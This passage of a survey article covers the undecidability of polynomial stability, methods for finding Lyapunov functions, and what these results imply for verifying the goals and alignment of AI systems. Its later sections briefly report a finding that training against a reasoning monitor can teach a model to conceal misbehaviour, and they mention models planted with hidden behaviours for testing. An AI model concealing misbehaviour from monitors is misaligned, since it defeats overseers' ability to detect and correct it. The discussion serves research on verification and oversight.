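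Some GAS fields that are not homogeneous have no rational Lyapunov function, so searching for one cannot confirm the stability of every GAS field. Shevchenko and colleagues leave open whether another search could.

| Question, in high enough dimension | Can an algorithm confirm every yes? | Can an algorithm confirm every no? |
|---|---|---|
| Is a homogeneous field of odd degree d ≥ 3 GAS? | Yes | No |
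| Is a homogeneous field of odd degree d ≥ 3 Lyapunov stable? | No method known, and impossible if Korda's supplement is right | No |
| Is a general polynomial field of degree d ≥ 3 GAS? | Open | No |
| Is a general polynomial field of degree d ≥ 3 locally asymptotically stable? | Open | No |

The last two rows include even degrees. To prove them, Shevchenko and colleagues take a homogeneous cubic field and add two variables with

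dw/dt = −w³, dz/dt = −z³ + w^d.

This pair of equations is globally asymptotically stable and does not interact with the cubic field, so the combined field of degree d is stable exactly when the cubic one is. Local and global asymptotic stability are equivalent for the cubic field, so both are undecidable for the combined one. This confirms Arnold's conjecture for asymptotic stability. The result Korda had announced for non-homogeneous fields concerned only global asymptotic stability.

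Shevchenko and Jun Liu used the GAS theorem to prove that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial control system with rational coefficients is globally controllable, meaning that a suitable input can steer it from any state to any other. Nor can any algorithm confirm controllability for every system that has it, so no type of checkable certificate covers all controllable systems. The same holds when the input enters the equations only through a constant matrix. These results prove one of Sontag's 1988 conjectures and disprove another. The preprint on GAS reports them without proof and refers to a companion paper.

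### Verification and open cases

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra generated the original results, including the main theorem, and formalized them in Lean on 26 July 2026, about eight weeks before the date on Korda's preprint. Shevchenko and colleagues then restructured the paper, with further help from AI models, and checked its arguments. They also compared the main formal statements with the written ones by hand.

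The Lean proof covers the whole main theorem, including the classical results that the argument uses, such as the required cases of the theorems on Hilbert's tenth problem and on horocycles. It relies only on Lean's standard axioms. To prove that stability can be confirmed, it uses a check on a finite grid and its own converse theorem instead of quantifier elimination and the theorem of Ahmadi and El Khadir, so this half of the result has two different proofs. The Lean proof also covers the corollaries for non-homogeneous fields.

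The first open case for homogeneous cubic fields is dimension three, both for GAS and for Lyapunov stability. For degree two, the only open question is whether Lyapunov stability is decidable. The method of lowering the degree cannot help there, because in a homogeneous field of even degree, the motion of the direction at −v is the motion at v run backwards. A cone that attracted nearby states on one side of the origin would therefore repel them on the other.

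## Classes and methods for which Lyapunov functions can be found

Homogeneous fields of degree three, for which stability is undecidable, converge slowly. Under dx/dt = −x³, for example, the state shrinks only like 1/√(2t). Many systems in engineering converge exponentially near their equilibrium, and stronger theorems hold for them. A field is *exponentially stable* on a region if every trajectory that starts there satisfies

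|x(t)| ≤ K|x(0)|e^(−λt)

for some fixed K ≥ 1 and λ > 0. The decay rate is λ, and K limits how far a trajectory can move away before it returns.

### Polynomial functions on a bounded region

*Exponentially Stable Nonlinear Systems have Polynomial Lyapunov Functions on Bounded Regions* (Peet, 2007) proves that a polynomial field that is exponentially stable on a ball has a polynomial Lyapunov function there. A converse theorem supplies a smooth V that lies between two multiples of |x|² and decreases along trajectories at a rate of at least γ|x|² for some γ > 0. Approximating V directly with Weierstrass's theorem allows a small fixed error, which is larger than γ|x|² close to the origin. Peet therefore takes the second-order Taylor polynomial m of V at the origin, approximates (V − m)/|x|² by a polynomial q, and uses m + q|x|², whose error is at most a small multiple of |x|². A similar construction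 also keeps the gradient close to that of V.

The theorem covers the planar field dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y, which has no global polynomial Lyapunov function. The field has a polynomial Lyapunov function on every ball, but the degree must grow with the radius because trajectories that start farther out can grow by a larger factor before they converge. Peet's proof gives no bound on the degree required.

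Peet and Papachristodoulou (2012), in *A Converse Sum of Squares Lyapunov Result with a Degree Bound*, supplied a bound. Let φ(s, x) be the state at time s on the trajectory that starts at x, and let

V(x) = ∫ |φ(s, x)|² ds, from s = 0 to δ.

This V changes along trajectories at the rate |φ(δ, x)|² − |x|². With δ = log(2K²)/(2λ), the first term is at most |x|²/2, so V falls at a rate of at least |x|²/2. This margin allows φ to be replaced by a sufficiently accurate approximation.

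The approximation is the Picard iteration, which starts from the zero function and repeatedly replaces a guess z(t, x) by x plus the integral of f(z) from time 0 to t. If f is a polynomial, every guess is a polynomial in x. The iteration converges reliably only over times shorter than about 1/(2L), where L bounds how fast f varies on a ball of radius 4Kr and r is the radius of the region. Peet and Papachristodoulou therefore chain N short intervals together and iterate k times on each. Each iteration after the first multiplies the degree by at most q, the degree of f, so the degree of V is less than

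2q^(Nk−1).

V is also a sum of squares, because it is the integral of a sum of squares. The theorem guarantees that −dV/dt is at least a positive multiple of |x|² on the region, but not that it is a sum of squares.

The numbers N and k depend on L, K and λ. N must exceed L·log(2K²)/λ, so the bound grows at least exponentially in 1/λ.

Peet and Papachristodoulou tested the degree bound on the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, dx/dt = −y, dy/dt = x − (1 − x²)y. From simulations in the unit ball they estimated L at 2.1, K at about 1 and λ at 0.542, which led to a V of degree 6. This V decreases on the ball of radius 0.25 but not on the unit ball. The estimate of λ is too high, because the eigenvalues of the linear part have real part −1/2 and no trajectory close to the origin can keep up a rate of 0.542. At the rate 1/2, K must be at least √3, and the theorem's formula then gives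 a degree bound above 10²⁰. The formula is therefore a very loose guide to the degree a search needs, since SOS searches at degrees 2 to 10 found Lyapunov functions for this system, on regions that grew with the degree.

### Why the degree bound does not decide stability

The degree bound makes the search for V finite, but only for given values of K and λ. If the search finds a V of the allowed degree, the system is exponentially stable on every sublevel set of V inside the region. If it fails, the estimate with those values of K and λ is false, though the system may still converge more slowly or after first moving farther from the equilibrium. Repeating the search with larger K and smaller λ eventually confirms the stability of every exponentially stable system, but it never confirms that a system is unstable.

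To decide stability this way, an algorithm would have to compute suitable values of K and λ from the coefficients. A homogeneous field of degree three or more has no suitable λ, so the theorem does not apply to the fields of Shevchenko and colleagues.

When one of Korda's fields F(x) − x is stable, the estimate holds with λ = 1 and with K equal to the largest factor by which trajectories of F move away from the origin. On large balls K cannot be smaller, because the term −x is negligible next to F far from the origin. No algorithm can compute a bound on this factor for all stable fields of this form, so the missing input to the degree formula is uncomputable.

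### Questions that allow a margin of error

A question about stability can become decidable if either answer is acceptable in borderline cases. For a homogeneous vector field, one algorithm that allows this divides the unit sphere of directions into small cells. For each cell, it overestimates the set of cells the direction can reach in a fixed time and the largest possible change in the logarithm of the distance from the origin. This gives a finite directed graph with a number on each edge.

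If the numbers around every closed loop of the network have a negative sum, every trajectory approaches the origin and the field is GAS. Otherwise, some loop has a nonnegative sum, and disturbances no larger than the rounding errors could drive the state around it forever without bringing it closer to the origin. For any tolerance δ, we can therefore use a fine enough network to show either that the field is GAS or that disturbances of relative size δ can prevent convergence. Both can be true at once, in which case the algorithm may give either answer.

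The planar cubic field of Liu and Fitzsimmons tolerates large disturbances. The disturbance considered here slows the rotation wherever the distance from the equilibrium grows and speeds it up wherever the distance shrinks. By direct calculation, the state still converges if the disturbance changes the speed of rotation by 30 per cent, but not if it changes it by 31 per cent. In general, no algorithm can choose, from the coefficients alone, a δ small enough to confirm the stability of every GAS field, because that would decide GAS.

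Solvers for formulas about real numbers use the same idea. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) describes solvers that report either that the system is safe up to a given number of steps or that some numerical perturbation of size at most δ would make it unsafe. These solvers also handle sines and exponentials, which Tarski's algorithm cannot. *A Model Checking-based Analysis Framework for Systems Biology Models* (2020) explains that they can also be used to find coefficients that make a given template a Lyapunov function when the vector field is not polynomial.

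To check a proposed V, the solver searches a bounded region for a state where dV/dt ≥ 0. If it finds none, V decreases throughout the region. If it reports a possible counterexample, this shows only that dV/dt ≥ −δ somewhere in the region, which is always true close to the origin. For example, if dx/dt = −x and V = x², then dV/dt = −2x², and with δ = 0.001 the solver can report any state within 0.022 of the origin as a possible counterexample.

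Verifiers therefore often leave out a small ball around the origin and prove convergence to a neighbourhood rather than to a point. *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations* (2020) discusses a matching definition by Gao and colleagues, *ε-stability*, which requires trajectories to stay close only for distances larger than ε.

Stability can remain undecidable even when a ball is left out. In a homogeneous field, the trajectories inside the ball are scaled copies of those outside, so ε-stability is equivalent to Lyapunov stability, which is undecidable. The solver can always return an answer because the region is bounded, V is given and the tolerance is positive.

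### Functions made of affine pieces

Peter Giesl and Sigurdur Hafstein, with several co-authors, developed a method that includes the margin for error in the construction of V. They divide a bounded region into simplices (triangles in the plane, tetrahedra in three dimensions). V is continuous and affine on each simplex, so the only unknowns are its values at the corners.

On one simplex the gradient g of V is constant. A point x in the simplex is a weighted average of the corners xᵢ, and f(x) differs from the same weighted average of the values f(xᵢ) by at most Bh². Here h is the diameter of the simplex and B depends on the second derivatives of f. Therefore

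g · f(x) ≤ max g · f(xᵢ) + |g|Bh²,

where the maximum is over the corners. If the right-hand side is negative, V decreases on the whole simplex, so finitely many conditions at the corners replace a condition at every state. They are linear in the unknowns, apart from |g|, which extra variables can bound, so a linear program can solve for V. No separate verification is needed, except for rounding errors in the solver.

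Because f approaches zero near the origin, the method needs a special arrangement of simplices there or must leave out a small neighbourhood. Giesl and Hafstein proved that, with the right arrangement, the linear program has a solution for every exponentially stable equilibrium once the simplices are small enough. The solution can cover any closed and bounded part of the set of states from which trajectories converge to the equilibrium.

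The system's dimension limits this method. A grid with 100 intervals along each axis has about 10,000 corners in two dimensions and about a trillion in six.

### Neural networks and the cost of checking them

A neural network with the common activation function ReLU, max(t, 0), also has a continuous and piecewise affine output, and training can move the boundaries between the pieces to where they are needed. Training only fits V to sampled states, however, so a verifier must then check the Lyapunov conditions on the whole region. If it finds a state that violates them, that state is added to the training data and training continues.

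The verifier in *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) lists all the affine pieces of V and checks each one separately. An affine function on a bounded polyhedron takes its minimum at a corner, so evaluating V at the corners is enough to determine whether it is positive. The gradient of V is constant on each piece, so the only nonlinearity in the decrease condition comes from f. A branch-and-bound search can check this condition exactly by splitting the piece until rigorous bounds determine the sign. In an example using the planar field with no polynomial Lyapunov function, on the square from −10 to 10, a candidate network with eight neurons splits the square into sixteen pieces, and the verifier finds violations in ten of them.

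Yarbrough and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a network is positive definite is coNP-complete. When the answer is no, a state where V is zero or negative is a short proof.

One can see the hardness from the puzzles in Ahmadi's reduction. For a puzzle with variables xᵢ, add a variable y and let

V = Σ ||xᵢ − y/2| − |y|/2| + |x₁ − x₂ + x₄| + …,

with one term at the end for each clause. Since |t| = max(t, 0) + max(−t, 0), a ReLU network of modest size can compute V. The terms in the sum vanish only if each xᵢ equals 0 or y, so V, like the quartic polynomial in that reduction, is zero at some state other than the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Now take the system in which every variable decays at the rate 1, such as dy/dt = −y. V changes at the rate −V, so it is a Lyapunov function exactly when the puzzle has no solution. The stability of this system is obvious, and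 yet checking the proposed certificate is hard.

In practice, the obstacle is the number of pieces. One layer of 100 neurons can cut the plane into up to 5,051 pieces and six-dimensional space into about 1.3 billion. Yarbrough and colleagues list the pieces of a network more than 150 times faster than competing tools and report stability proofs for systems that existing verifiers could not handle.

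*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) instead uses bounds on the second and third derivatives of smooth networks and a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors. It reports results for six systems, but also reports that the computation required grows rapidly with the dimension and that very large systems remain a fundamental challenge. *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026) reports that general-purpose solvers often run out of time on neural candidates with only four to six variables.

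### Learning to guess formulas

A short formula is easier to check than a neural network. Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to translate the equations of a system into a formula for V. The training requires many systems with known Lyapunov functions. Because no general method finds these functions, Alfarano and colleagues chose V first and then constructed a system for which it works.

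Take V = x⁴ + y², whose gradient is (4x³, 2y). The field (−4x³, −2y) points against the gradient. The field (−y, 2x³) is perpendicular to it, so adding any multiple of this field does not affect dV/dt. Adding x times it gives

dx/dt = −4x³ − xy, dy/dt = 2x⁴ − 2y,

along which V changes at the rate −16x⁶ − 4y². Writing down this system from V takes a few lines, but recovering V from the system is the hard direction. The general recipe also multiplies the components of −∇V by random squares, combines several perpendicular fields, and simplifies the result so that the model cannot read V off the equations.

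The main training set contained a million polynomial systems with two to five equations. Alfarano and colleagues added 300 examples that an SOS solver had solved in the forward direction. These examples made up only 0.03 per cent of the data, but they raised the success rate from 73 to 83 per cent on a separate set of systems that SOS solvers can handle.

The trained model proposes up to 50 formulas for each system. For polynomial systems, an SOS solver verifies the inequalities. For other systems, a numerical search looks for violations, and a solver with a numerical tolerance verifies the inequalities in a ball around the origin. If a check runs out of time, the answer counts as wrong.

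To test the method on new problems, Alfarano and colleagues generated random systems and removed only those with an eigenvalue that makes the origin unstable. On 60,412 polynomial systems with two to five equations, their best model found a Lyapunov function for 10.1 per cent. The best earlier method, the neural method LyzNet, found one for 2.1 per cent, and an SOS solver found one for 0.7 per cent. On 19,746 non-polynomial systems with two or three equations, the model succeeded on 12.7 per cent and LyzNet on 3.5 per cent. Further training on 1,000 of the model's own verified answers raised its success rate on a new set of random polynomial systems from 9.6 to 11.9 per cent. The model also found a Lyapunov function for the quadratic field that has no polynomial one.

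Nobody knows how many of the random systems are stable, so the 10.1 per cent could be most of the systems that have a Lyapunov function or a small part of them. Alfarano and colleagues also require only that V never increase, which proves that trajectories stay bounded but not that they converge. The systems have at most five equations.

### Separating the formula from its coefficients

Fu and colleagues use a language model with about two billion parameters to propose sets of up to ten terms, such as x², xy or x·eˣ, for a candidate Lyapunov function V. The model leaves out the coefficients. Since V and dV/dt are linear in the coefficients, a convex program then finds the ones that best satisfy the Lyapunov inequalities at 2,000 sampled states. If all 50 proposals fail, a local search adds, removes or swaps terms. The terms this search finds for other systems are added to the language model's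 training data.

All methods had the same five-minute limit per system and the same checks on 600 synthetic systems and 109 examples from published control papers. The table gives the share of systems for which each method found an accepted function. "Best neural method" is the highest score among three tools, including LyzNet.

| Test set | Fu and colleagues | SOSTOOLS (SOS search) | Transformer of Alfarano and colleagues | Best neural method |
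|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 non-polynomial, 2–3 equations | 54% | not applicable | 30% | 25% |
| 200 polynomial, 2–3 equations | 56% | 43% | 22% | 12% |
| 200 polynomial, 2–5 equations | 54% | 45% | 19% | 10% |
| 109 from the literature | 84% | 62% | 38% | 58% |

SOSTOOLS, the standard SOS package, does about twice as well as the transformer on polynomial systems. The SOS solver that scored 0.7 per cent in the earlier study was a Python counterpart written for that study, and it solves only about half as many of these systems as SOSTOOLS does. The earlier comparison therefore understated what SOS search can do.

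The percentages in the two papers are not comparable because the test sets differ. The checks combine formal proofs with dense sampling and numerical searches for violations. The counts include functions that passed only the numerical checks, so some accepted functions have not been proven to be Lyapunov functions.

Both methods choose among the guesses of a trained model. *A constrained symbolic regression approach for Lyapunov function discovery* (2026) instead chooses the expression and its coefficients together by solving a single optimisation problem, with sampled trajectories as data, and aims to find the global optimum.

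### When only exact coefficients work

Numerical fitting fails if V must have exact coefficients. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2025), in *Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions*, give the example

dx/dt = −x³ + x⁵y, dy/dt = −y³ − x⁶.

For V = x² + y² the terms in x⁶y cancel, and V changes at the rate −2x⁴ − 2y⁴. If the coefficient of y² is 1.001 instead of 1, a term −0.002x⁶y remains, and V increases at (100, −1). The difference would barely affect a program that fits coefficients to samples near the origin.

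A simple algebraic rule finds the exact coefficients. A polynomial that is never positive cannot have odd degree, and neither can its lowest-degree part. For V = ax² + by² + cxy, the terms of highest degree in dV/dt are

(2a − 2b)x⁶y − cx⁷ + cx⁵y².

They have degree seven, so they must all vanish, which gives a = b and c = 0. Applying such rules before a numerical search reduces the number of unknowns and removes constraints that rounding would violate.

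Liu and Fitzsimmons also automate convergence proofs that use functions whose time derivative is never positive but is sometimes zero. For the system dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −x³ − y³, the function V = x⁴ + 2y² has dV/dt = −4y⁴, which is zero on the horizontal axis. But wherever y = 0 and x ≠ 0, the fifth time derivative of V is −96x¹². So no trajectory can remain on the axis except at the origin, and the system is GAS. A solver can check this kind of condition without computing the set where dV/dt is zero.

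The same tools can prove that a system is not GAS by finding a function that never increases along trajectories, is zero at the origin and is negative at some other state. Liu and Fitzsimmons use such functions to quickly disprove stability for randomly generated systems with up to ten variables. Because GAS is undecidable, for some systems both the search for a Lyapunov function and the search for a disproof run forever.

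## What the results say about the goals of trained AI systems

A Lyapunov function resembles a goal in that the system's behaviour always moves it in the same direction. This resemblance suggests an argument that the hardness results also apply to trained AI systems. Suppose we call a system optimizing if it reliably ends up in the same small set of outcomes, wherever it starts. A converse theorem then provides a function that decreases as the system runs, and we can read this function as the system's *implicit objective*, whether or not the system represents it internally. On this argument, no algorithm finds implicit objectives in general, because none finds Lyapunov functions in general.

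The whole argument does not seem to have been published, but most of its parts have. The idea of an optimizing system comes from Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020), which defines it as a system that evolves toward a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and still does so after a disturbance. A team building a house is an example because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight, while a satellite is not, because a push leaves it in a new orbit. Flint notes that the concept is very close to a dynamical system with attractors, and converse theorems apply to such systems.

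Researchers who argue that the goals or safety of AI systems are undecidable usually start from Rice's theorem instead of Lyapunov functions. The theorem says that if some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the function it computes has that property. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) applies this to AI models whose outputs a judge function accepts or rejects. Given any program, one can construct a model that first runs the program and behaves acceptably only if the program halts. An algorithm that could tell whether any given model is acceptable would therefore solve the halting problem.

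### What a falling quantity reveals

Flint's definition is broad enough to include a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley and a tree that grows back after someone cuts it. The wiki page *Defining optimization* calls attractors "boring optimization", since people usually reserve the word "optimization" for something surprising or impressive. One reviewer of Flint's essay objected that the definition also covers pandemics and runaway global warming. The reviewer thinks an agent must also learn, meaning it can reach its target in many environments without knowing in advance which one it is in.

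The definition also leaves out some AI systems, such as Flint's example of a feed-forward network that identifies faces. The network maps each image to an answer and stops, so it has no trajectory that could converge. Where the definition applies, the system includes both the agent and its surroundings. A Lyapunov function for a household robot would therefore depend on the state of the whole house, and computing it would require a model of the house.

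Even when a system converges, a Lyapunov function contains much less information than a goal. Under dx/dt = −x, dy/dt = −y, every state moves straight to the origin, and both x² + y² and x² + 100y² are Lyapunov functions. The first is larger at (3, 0) than at (0, 1), and the second is smaller, so they give opposite preferences between those states. The second equals the first times a factor between 1 and 100 that depends only on the state's direction from the origin. That direction stays constant along each trajectory, so multiplying by any such factor gives a function that still decreases. Every Lyapunov function for a system has its minimum where the system ends up and decreases along each trajectory, but two of them can rank states on different trajectories in opposite orders.

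A system that reaches its target in finitely many steps always has a simple falling quantity, the number of steps left, which one can compute at any state by running the system from there and counting. Because this function exists whatever the target and mechanism, it doesn't explain why the system behaves as it does. *Defining optimization* raises a similar difficulty, which is that for any trajectory, someone can claim that the system was optimizing for exactly that outcome. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that such measurements only show how well a formal model fits a system. Even when V provably falls along trajectories, calling V the system's goal is an interpretation.

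The stability problem also differs from the problem of recovering an AI system's goal because its input includes the equilibrium, whereas the system's goal is not known in advance.

Finally, the argument's conclusion does not follow from its first premise, that the system converges. The undecidability theorems concern classes that mix stable and unstable systems. No algorithm can decide which homogeneous polynomial fields are GAS, but if we already know that a field is GAS, the search for a rational Lyapunov function always eventually succeeds.

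### Two systems with a known objective

In some systems, we know which quantity falls because we designed them to reduce it. Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of two by gradient descent. It starts from the estimate x = 1 and repeatedly subtracts 0.001 times the slope of the loss L = (x² − 2)². Flint points out that if someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, the later steps correct it.

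Flint describes the basin of attraction as every value that the variable can hold, but direct calculation gives a smaller one. If x is 16, the next step gives −0.256, and the program settles at −√2, where the loss is also zero. If the absolute value of x is above 22.4, the estimate grows in magnitude without limit. Below 22.4, the loss falls at every step unless x is 0 or ±√2, so the loss is a Lyapunov function near each of the two roots.

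Training a neural network works the same way, with billions of weights in place of x, though in practice each step uses a random sample of the data, so the loss falls only on average. But the loss is the objective of the training process, which changes the weights. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, and the text, the robot's position or the contents of a memory change instead. The people who trained the network know the loss exactly and can still be wrong about how the network will behave in a new setting.

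The *Hopfield network*, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982 as a model of memory, has a known falling quantity for its behaviour as well. Each unit has the value +1 or −1. The units update one at a time. Unit i adds up the values of the other units, each multiplied by a weight w_ij for the effect of unit j on unit i, and takes the sign of the total hᵢ as its new value. Take three units with symmetric weights:

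w₁₂ = w₂₁ = 3, w₁₃ = w₃₁ = 2, w₂₃ = w₃₂ = −1.

The *energy* has one term for each pair of units, the product of their values times minus their weight, so we can read it off the weights:

E = −3s₁s₂ − 2s₁s₃ + s₂s₃.

| Pattern (its mirror image has the same energy) | Energy |
|---|---|
| (+, +, +) | −4 |
| (+, +, −) | −2 |
| (+, −, +) | 0 |
| (−, +, +) | 6 |

The terms of E that contain sᵢ add up to −sᵢhᵢ. An update gives sᵢ the same sign as hᵢ, so the energy falls by 2|hᵢ| whenever a unit changes. At (−, +, +), for example, h₁ = 3 + 2 = 5, so unit 1 changes to +1 and the energy falls by 10, from 6 to −4. At (+, +, +), the three totals hᵢ are 5, 2 and 1, all positive, so no unit changes.

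Now change the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 from 3 to −3 and leave everything else alone. The total h₁ = 3s₂ + 2s₃ always has the sign of s₂, and h₂ = −3s₁ − s₃ always has the opposite sign to s₁. At rest, s₁ would have to equal s₂ and s₂ would have to equal −s₁, which is impossible. If the units update in the order 1, 2, 3, the network runs through

(+, −, +), (−, −, +), (−, +, +), (−, +, −), (+, +, −), (+, −, −)

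and then starts again. The old energy takes the values 0, −2, 6, 0, −2, 6 along this loop, so it rises by 8 every time unit 2 changes. No other function of the pattern can fall at every step either, because it would have to return to its starting value.

The proof fails because a pair of units has one term in the energy but two weights in the updates. When the two weights differ, the terms that contain s₂ no longer add up to −s₂h₂, so a change that agrees with h₂ can raise the energy. The energy is then no longer guaranteed to fall, but it still can. For example, if the effect of unit 1 on unit 2 were 2 instead of 3, h₂ would still always have the sign of s₁, so every update would be the same as before and the energy would still fall.

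Symmetric weights do not guarantee that the energy falls, because the update rule matters too. If all three units of the symmetric network update at once, the pattern (−, +, +) turns into (+, −, −) and back again forever, and the energy stays at its highest value, 6. With the same weights, the energy falls if the units update one at a time.

Even when we know the energy function, finding the state with the lowest energy is NP-hard. A network with many units can have a large number of local minima and can settle in any of them. If every weight is −1 or 0, finding the lowest is the same as max-cut, the classical NP-hard problem of splitting the nodes of a graph into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

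Ordinary training does not make a recurrent network's weights symmetric, so we cannot read off an energy for it in this way. Similarly, the stability of Blondel and colleagues' clipped-linear networks is easy to decide only when the weights are symmetric.

### Behaviour that never settles

Many AI systems have no resting state. One of Flint's examples of an optimizing system is a person trying to make money, which Flint notes has no fixed point because there is no upper bound on the amount of money.

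A theorem by Charles Conley still supplies a falling quantity for some systems of this kind. *The fundamental theorem of dynamical systems* (Norton, 1995) presents the theorem for the repeated application of a continuous map on a compact space. A state is *chain recurrent* if the system can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges at each step. Conley's *complete Lyapunov function* falls along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent states and is constant on each connected group of them.

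If we count one round of three updates in the asymmetric network as a single step, the patterns (+, −, +) and (−, +, −) alternate forever, and each of the other six patterns reaches this pair after one round. The function that is 0 on the pair and 1 on the other six is a complete Lyapunov function. It identifies the loop but does not distinguish between the patterns in it. If a system keeps returning close to all its states, like a point moving around a circle at constant speed, its complete Lyapunov function is constant, and we learn nothing from it. An AI system that runs indefinitely may spend most of its time in such a recurrent part of its state space.

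### One network and all networks

Like the undecidability theorems for vector fields, Rice's theorem applies to a whole class and, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) stresses, not to any particular function. The networks trained so far form a finite set, so the theorem does not rule out an algorithm that gives the right answer for each of them, though it does not help anyone find those answers.

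The undecidability proofs for recurrent networks store an endless tape in the digits of a number, but computers store numbers with a fixed number of bits. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) note in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a recurrent network with D stored numbers of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states. An algorithm can follow every state until it reaches a target or repeats, so every question about where the network ends up is decidable. With three numbers of 8 bits there are about 17 million states, which a laptop can check. With 1,000 numbers of 16 bits, the number of states has 4,817 digits, which is too many to check one by one.

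Decidable problems of this kind can therefore be out of reach in practice. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove this for a simplified transformer, in which each position takes its information from the single position with the highest score. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text at all is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with an exponential amount of memory. A transformer of size N can count up to numbers of the order of 2^(2^N), so the shortest text it accepts may be enormously long. A model with a limited context window avoids this difficulty but still has a huge number of possible inputs, about 10^5,000,000 if it reads up to a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000.

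*Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) shows that, even with only four units per layer, it is NP-complete to decide whether a feed-forward ReLU network maps some input from a given convex set to an output in another given set. The proof stacks copies of a network that carries out part of one step of a machine, so that a deeper network simulates a longer computation. If the network feeds its output back into itself without limit, and the arithmetic is exact, it can carry out any computation.

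Finite precision doesn't guarantee that questions about an agent's behavior are decidable if the agent can write to files with unlimited storage. The network then plays the role of a Turing machine's finite set of internal states, and the files play the role of its tape, so questions such as whether the agent will ever finish its task include the halting problem. Real storage is limited, but one terabyte already allows 2^(8,000,000,000,000) different contents, which is too many to check exhaustively.

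Even if a system is guaranteed to halt, questions about its behavior can remain undecidable when its inputs are unlimited. For example, a program could receive a number n, run some machine for n steps and output a warning if the machine has stopped by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs a warning amounts to solving the halting problem. To make the question decidable, one has to limit the inputs as well as the running time.

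### The case for a real limit

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, makes the strongest claim, that no verifier for a sufficiently general AI can be infallible, complete and fast at once. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an algorithm can check one fixed finite system but argues that this helps little, because a system that modifies itself may next run in an unchecked configuration. A guarantee would have to hold in finite configurations of every size. By a 1950 theorem of Boris Trakhtenbrot, no algorithm can confirm every statement of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures. The proof uses a statement that describes a machine's run on a finite grid of times and tape positions, and such a grid exists exactly when the machine halts.

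Gumbau Mezquita applies the same reasoning to self-modification. Even if a property holds now, no algorithm can decide for every system whether it will still hold after the next change, because that change can depend on the result of an arbitrary computation. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervision by a second AI does not help, because a supervisor that could audit a general AI would itself be a general AI and would need its own supervisor.

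The argument about supervisors is weak, because checking a certificate can be much easier than finding one. Tarski's algorithm can check a proposed rational Lyapunov function for any polynomial field, even though the search for one has no computable bound. A supervisor that only checks proofs can therefore be less capable than the system that produces them.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that deciding whether a feed-forward network has a given alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, and that the same question is undecidable for architectures that can carry out any computation. Agarwal also shows that no finite number of observations can certify such a property in general when the range of inputs is unlimited. Großmann grants that these are worst-case results and that many restricted systems may be easy to check. But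 anyone who promises that a system is safe in all conditions has to cover the worst case too.

The worst cases in the proofs are artificial. Ahmadi's vector fields encode logic puzzles and Korda's encode a machine that restarts itself, whereas training produces networks by adjusting weights to fit data. But training can still favour systems that are hard to check, even though no one designs them to be. Großmann's survey cites a finding that training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can teach it to conceal misbehaviour. Users can also search for inputs on which a model fails, so its inputs are not a random sample.

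A rough description of a system's objective might be enough where an exact one is out of reach, but Großmann points out that small errors add up at scale. A description that is wrong in one case in a million would be wrong a thousand times in a billion uses. Approximation also does not always make the computation easier. In Bhattacharjee's quadratic systems, which come with a proof of stability, even roughly estimating how much energy can remain is NP-hard.

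### The case for a limit on general methods only

The theorems rule out a method that gives the right answer for every system, but not one that returns either "stable" or "unknown" and is always right when it returns "stable". The sum-of-squares search works this way, and engineers use it although it misses many stable systems. A regulator or developer could likewise refuse any AI system that such a method cannot certify. This would also reject some safe systems, and nobody knows how many of those would be useful.

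Designers can also choose to build systems that have a known Lyapunov function. Bacciotti and Rosier wrote down the function first and then constructed a vector field that decreases it, and Hopfield's symmetric weights guarantee in advance that the network has an energy function. *Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, would extend this approach to AI systems by combining a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. Großmann objects that the guarantee is only as good as the world model, and that an accurate model is a strong assumption in an open, changing environment. This is a serious problem, but it concerns knowledge of the world and would remain even if every mathematical question about the model were decidable.

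The same approach can be applied to self-modification. A system could change itself only when it has a proof that the change preserves the property, and a simple program could check that proof. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such safeguards, including code that comes with its own proof, and concludes that each gives up either the freedom to change in any way, a fixed limit on verification time, or an exact guarantee. Engineers already give up the first when they limit a controller to a class of designs they can analyse.

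Both sides agree about the mathematics. Großmann accepts that narrow, well-specified problems have solutions under restricted conditions, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed system can be checked at one moment. They disagree with the defenders of verification about whether the AI systems people want to build will meet such restrictions. The undecidability of stability does not settle this, because it does not show which systems training produces.

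## Attempts to recover objectives from trained networks

Researchers who study the goals of a trained network search its neurons for the part that produces a behaviour, infer a reward from what the network does, or question it to get it to reveal something about its goals. They rarely look for a Lyapunov function. Complexity theorists have analysed the search through neurons, and learning theorists have analysed reward inference. Experimenters have tested questioning and several other methods on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour.

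### Searching for circuits

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's neurons and the connections between them. Many researchers hope that each of a network's abilities comes from a small circuit that people can study by itself. If one part of a network computed how good an outcome is, finding that part would be a step toward recovering the network's objective. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard it is to find circuits in multilayer perceptrons, the simple layered networks that are also a component of transformers.

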